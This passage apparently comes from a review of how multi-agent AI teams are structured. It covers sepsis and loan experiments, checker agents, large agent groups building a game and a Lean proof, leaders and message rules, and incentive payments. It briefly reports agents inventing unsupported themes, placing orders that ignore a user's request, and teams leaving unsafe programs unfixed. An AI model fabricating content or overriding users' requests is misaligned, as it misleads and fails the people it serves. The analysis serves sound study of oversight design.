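The two goals conflict by design, so a safer program saves less money. With both the document and the lead, programs caught about 9 more of the 28 sepsis cases on average. Treating those patients instead of discharging them costs an extra $3,500 each, which adds at least $310 to the average cost per patient. Any healthy patients the program also treats raise the average further. In the news task, the most popular articles are mostly misinformation, so a safer list gets fewer views.

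A cautious program can also get the same safety score as an accurate one. A program that treats everybody catches every case, and 31% of the sepsis runs caught every case. A designer who cares about both goals should therefore compare how many healthy patients the programs treat when they catch the same number of cases.

The single agent's score is also a debatable target for the team. With Mythos Preview, the document and lead raised the team's sepsis score by 84 points. Since the score can't exceed 100%, the ordinary team must have caught fewer than 16% of cases. The single agent scored 60 points higher than the ordinary team, so it caught at most about 75%, well short of the 95% goal.

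#### Why nobody fixed the problem

Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen it miss sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. In ordinary teams, an agent saw the program miss cases in only about 27% of sepsis runs.

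The researchers then compared runs that were alike in these three respects to see how much of each arrangement's advantage remained. The single agent's lead over the team fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, and the safety lead's gain fell from 26.4 to 6.4. The safety document's gain fell only slightly, from 15.2 to 14.4. The document seems to work differently, by making each coder more cautious about its own module, which may be why it combines well with a lead.

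This is good evidence that testing and fixing matter on the sepsis task, but it overstates how much they explain. The agents chose whether to test, so runs with testing may have differed in other ways. A "fix" meant an attempt to catch more cases, which would naturally go with a higher score. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each run's result beforehand, though it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's lead, and even that could be due to chance.

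Newer models did not remove the need for such changes. Shen and colleagues almost closed the sepsis gap by upgrading to Opus 4.5, but in these experiments the gap was about 5 points with Opus 4.1, 35 with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A designer can't predict how a team will behave from its model's generation or from its results on another task.

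The researchers also repeated the ten consulting jobs with an ethics lead outside the chain of delegation who had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, adding this lead alone raised the ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so the results may not carry over to other developers' models.

### Who speaks first and who sees the sources

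A designer can also change only the order in which the agents speak, keeping every agent and prompt the same. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on loan decisions in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. A topology is the pattern of who sees whose output, and in what order. Four agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The researchers tried the four roles in all 24 possible orders, using 5,760 invented applications that covered every combination of a few values for income, credit score, age and other attributes.

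With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the share of approved loans ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the speaking order. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the range was 14 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives larger ranges, 59 points for small models and over 21 for large ones, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

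Agents built on the large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error. Bajaj and colleagues take this as a sign that the first opinion carries through the chain unchanged. But agents also agree when a case is easy, so agreement alone doesn't show copying. Comparing approval rates across the study's 24 speaking orders would be a sharper test. If every agent copied the first speaker, there would be only four different rates, one for each role that can go first.

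The researchers also had the four agents assess each application separately and pass their opinions to a fifth agent, the judge. This removes the effect of speaking order, since no agent sees another's opinion. With the 3B model, however, the judge approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those with poor credit. With the 70B model, the approval rate rose from 75% for poor credit to 90% for good credit.

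That comparison weakens the claim in the paper's title that safety and fairness depend on topology and "not on Model Scale or Alignment". The same arrangement was nearly useless with one model and workable with another, so the designer has to choose the model and the arrangement together. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the best architecture varied with the task. The loan experiment shows that a designer can't assume results from one order will hold for another. It doesn't show which order is best, because the roles had different priorities and the researchers weren't trying to establish a correct lending policy.

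#### A critic that can't open the sources

The main idea of *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) is to give agents access to different information. Human institutions don't assume that every member is reliable. Auditors check accounts that someone else prepared, and reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Waites applied the same principle to a system for writing documents. The Composer agent writes a draft from a set of sources. The Corroborator sees the draft and the sources, and rejects any draft with an unsupported claim. The Critic sees the draft and the assignment but not the sources, and scores the draft out of 100. Drafts go back to the Composer until they reach 85.

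The Critic has no access to the sources because a reader who already knows the evidence can fill gaps in an argument without noticing them, which the eventual reader can't do. The Critic might not follow an instruction to ignore the sources, so Waites gave it no tool that could open them.

In one project, the Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research, but its only source was a list of search results with titles and snippets. It invented themes in the first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. In the second, it admitted the problem but delivered nothing. The third draft listed the papers, which was honest but didn't fulfil the assignment, and the Critic gave it 28. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, which earned 85. This result required both checkers, because the Corroborator alone would have passed the list of papers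 and the Critic alone might have passed the invented themes.

Waites reports 474 projects, of which 69% finished, at an average cost of $0.29 each. The Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it checked. This rate doesn't show that it could tell good drafts from bad, though Waites takes it as a sign of that, because a coin toss would also reject about half. Nobody compared its verdicts with those of human experts on a sample of drafts. Scores rose by an average of 25 points between first and last drafts, but much of that rise follows from the rule that a draft had to reach 85 to pass.

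The system also wrote most of the paper about itself, and the agents that learned to refuse had access to theories about how institutions encourage honesty. Waites accepts that these observations come from a working system, without a controlled comparison. To test the separation, researchers could give the Critic the sources in half the projects and have people judge the results without knowing which projects those were. Until someone does this, the separation is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is unknown.

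### A game and a theorem

Structure seems to matter most in large groups. Two projects, one with up to 80 agents and the other with up to 1,000, had very different results. In August 2026, Anthropic described groups of 10 to 80 agents that each had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own machine, and the group shared a forum and a codebase. The games were poor, and prompts that listed types of team or appointed a chief executive made little difference.

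The model's generation changed how the agents worked together. In groups of 80, agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the main code and those on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes.

Those newer models avoided clashes mainly by staying out of one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote a fraction w of a file, others wrote 1 − w of it, and the score averages 1 − w over the agent's files, giving more weight to the files it wrote more of:

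sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.09 + 0.09) / 1 = 0.18. The typical agent on the newer models had a low score. Only groups running on Sonnet 5 both merged most of their changes and worked on shared files. A high merge rate is weak evidence of teamwork, since agents can also achieve one by building separate parts of the game.

The other project was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

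Moving to a platform called Prove2Me solved this. It keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Any agent can split a statement or look up which unproved statements are ready for work. Each statement has its own file, so agents don't edit the same one. With this platform and a researcher's direction, dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days.

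In a later run, Anthropic replaced the platform with general tools. One lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, shared a codebase and an ordinary SQL database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. The lead was instructed to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were instructed to expect work from it. No researcher steered them, although a program sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the earlier run and producing a proof one seventh as long.

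#### Why the proof was easier to share

Mathematical statements are a good way to divide work between agents. Once the group has fixed the exact wording of a lemma, one agent can prove it while another uses it in a larger proof, and neither needs to follow the other's progress. Work on a game is harder to divide this way, because a change to the combat rules can affect the map, the items and the interface, and no single statement records what the other agents can rely on.

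A grader also tested everything the agents submitted for the proof, and Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it, however confident its author is. Anthropic complained that the games ran at a speed people couldn't follow and had baffling interfaces. A program could have measured the speed, but would have had more trouble judging the interfaces.

The database let agents claim tasks atomically, as the task files did in Carlini's compiler project. Having agents claim their own tasks also saves the lead time. If a lead spent one minute assigning a task to each of 999 helpers, one round would take nearly 17 hours.

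Even a well-organised group needs enough hardware. When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The group of 1,000 worked only after each agent had its own machine.

These explanations fit the results, but the two projects differed in too many ways to test them. The proof project used newer models, and Anthropic gave the agents in its second run 59 intermediate milestones as well as the final theorem, and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier run, so part of the work of dividing the problem was done. The clearest evidence that structure helps is that the agents in the original proof project failed before they had the shared graph and succeeded afterwards. However, Martin gives no figures for those early attempts, and the researcher's direction may also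 have helped. Having a group of agents build a game with the same database and a set of automatic tests would show how much of the success can transfer.

### Leaders, priorities and unread messages

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that a leader doesn't help with every problem. The agents in the study each served a different user and had no shared goal, so the results aren't strictly aggregation failures. But the researchers scored the outcome for the group and compared the agents with a single coordinator that served every user. The separate agents generally did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

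In one setting, 4 to 16 agents working for researchers share a token budget too small for all their jobs. Each researcher explains how important their own jobs are. With Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. As the groups grew, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

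Adding a lead with no jobs of its own helped groups of every size, whether the lead controlled the jobs or only gave advice. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but groups of sixteen did not.

Another setting suggests that the stated priorities may matter more than the leader. Four agents each wanted to merge a change before a deadline, but there wasn't time to test all four. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for a coordinator. With a lead, a stated priority order and an early announcement of which change to drop, both models reached 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead, and so did Sonnet 5 agents when they were also told to drop the last change. The results with a lead come from only five runs of each of three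 scenarios.

#### A rule that blocks the order

In a third setting, a group places a food order or books a trip together, and one user has a request, such as ordering only a side dish. That user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent that would place the order. But in a third to a half of cases, that agent placed the order before the message had reached its context (the text it can read when it acts). Groups honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent could see it, and 19% to 36% of the time when it couldn't.

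The researchers reran failed group orders with different changes. The table shows how often the reruns honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The first row serves as a baseline because many failures don't repeat. With Opus 5, 73% of the failed orders succeeded under the rule about messages, but 45.5% would have succeeded on a second try anyway. The rule's gain is therefore about 28 points with Opus 5 and 32 with Sonnet 5.

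A lead made no difference here because the lead could also order too early. When the researchers put rules against ordering early or overriding other users in a file that every agent read, groups did better but still much worse than the coordinator. An agent may accept such a rule and still not know that a message is waiting, but the program that takes the order can check for one.

Better instructions sometimes helped more than a change of structure. In the fourth setting, patients' agents had to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Many agents put their patient on a waiting list or booked a later day instead. New instructions told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. With Opus 5, these instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for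 a coordinator. The agents had mostly lacked a clear procedure, and each could follow one without help from the others. Opus 5 agents without the new instructions also did better when they couldn't message one another (81.0% success, against 69.5%), perhaps because they could already share what mattered through the clinic's notes on each patient.

Paliskara and colleagues conclude that the right fix depends on the environment. A designer can often find it by asking what the group lacked when it failed. For example, the agents sharing a budget had no common ranking of their jobs, and the agent placing the food order had not read its messages.

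### Paying agents to leave a bad equilibrium

Incentives can change the behavior of agents that learn from their rewards. A temporary extra reward for one particular action can move such agents out of a poor equilibrium. Difference rewards can't do this, because they leave every equilibrium of the original game in place.

In the file-format game, suppose a designer pays each agent an extra u whenever it chooses the new format. If agent A expects B to choose new with probability p, the new format is worth 10p + u to A and the old one is worth 6(1 − p). New is the better choice when

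p > (6 − u) / 16

Without a payment, the threshold is 3/8, so two agents that each choose the new format a quarter of the time will learn to drop it. A payment of 3 lowers the threshold to 3/16, so the same two agents will learn to choose the new format more often. Once each chooses it more than 3/8 of the time, the designer can stop paying and the agents will still reach "both new". Two agents that always choose the old format need a payment of more than 6 to start switching.

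The difficulty is that a designer may not know how the agents learn. Slow learners need payments for longer, and stopping too early lets them slide back. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, look for a payment plan that works for every learning rule on a list of candidates. The plan can depend on everything the agents have done so far, so their response to early payments helps to reveal which rule they follow. Huang and colleagues choose the plan that maximises

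average over the candidate rules of [β × final result − total payments]

Here the final result measures how close the agents end up to the behaviour the designer wants, and β sets how much that matters compared with the payments. If some plan can bring the agents close to that behaviour under every candidate rule, then with a large enough β the chosen plan provably does so too. No other plan could lower the payments or improve the result under one rule without raising the payments or worsening the result under at least one rule.

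The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The designer knows the game, including every payoff.
- The agents are "Markovian", meaning that their next strategy depends only on their current strategy and the current rewards.
- The true learning rule is on the designer's finite list, and the designer can simulate every rule on it.
- Payments can't be negative and have an upper limit.
- The designer can see the agents' strategies, and gets only one attempt with the real agents, lasting a known number of steps.

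The assumption that the designer has only one attempt is realistic, since a designer often can't reset agents that have already learned. The other assumptions suit small games and simple learning algorithms better than groups of language models. An agent that keeps a record of its past work may respond to a payment that ended ten rounds ago, so it isn't Markovian. Few designers could list every way such an agent might adapt, and an agent whose model is no longer being trained may not respond to numerical rewards at all.

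If the payoff table were wrong and the new format were actually worse than the old one, the same payments would move both agents from the better equilibrium to the worse one, and the agents would stay there after the payments stopped.
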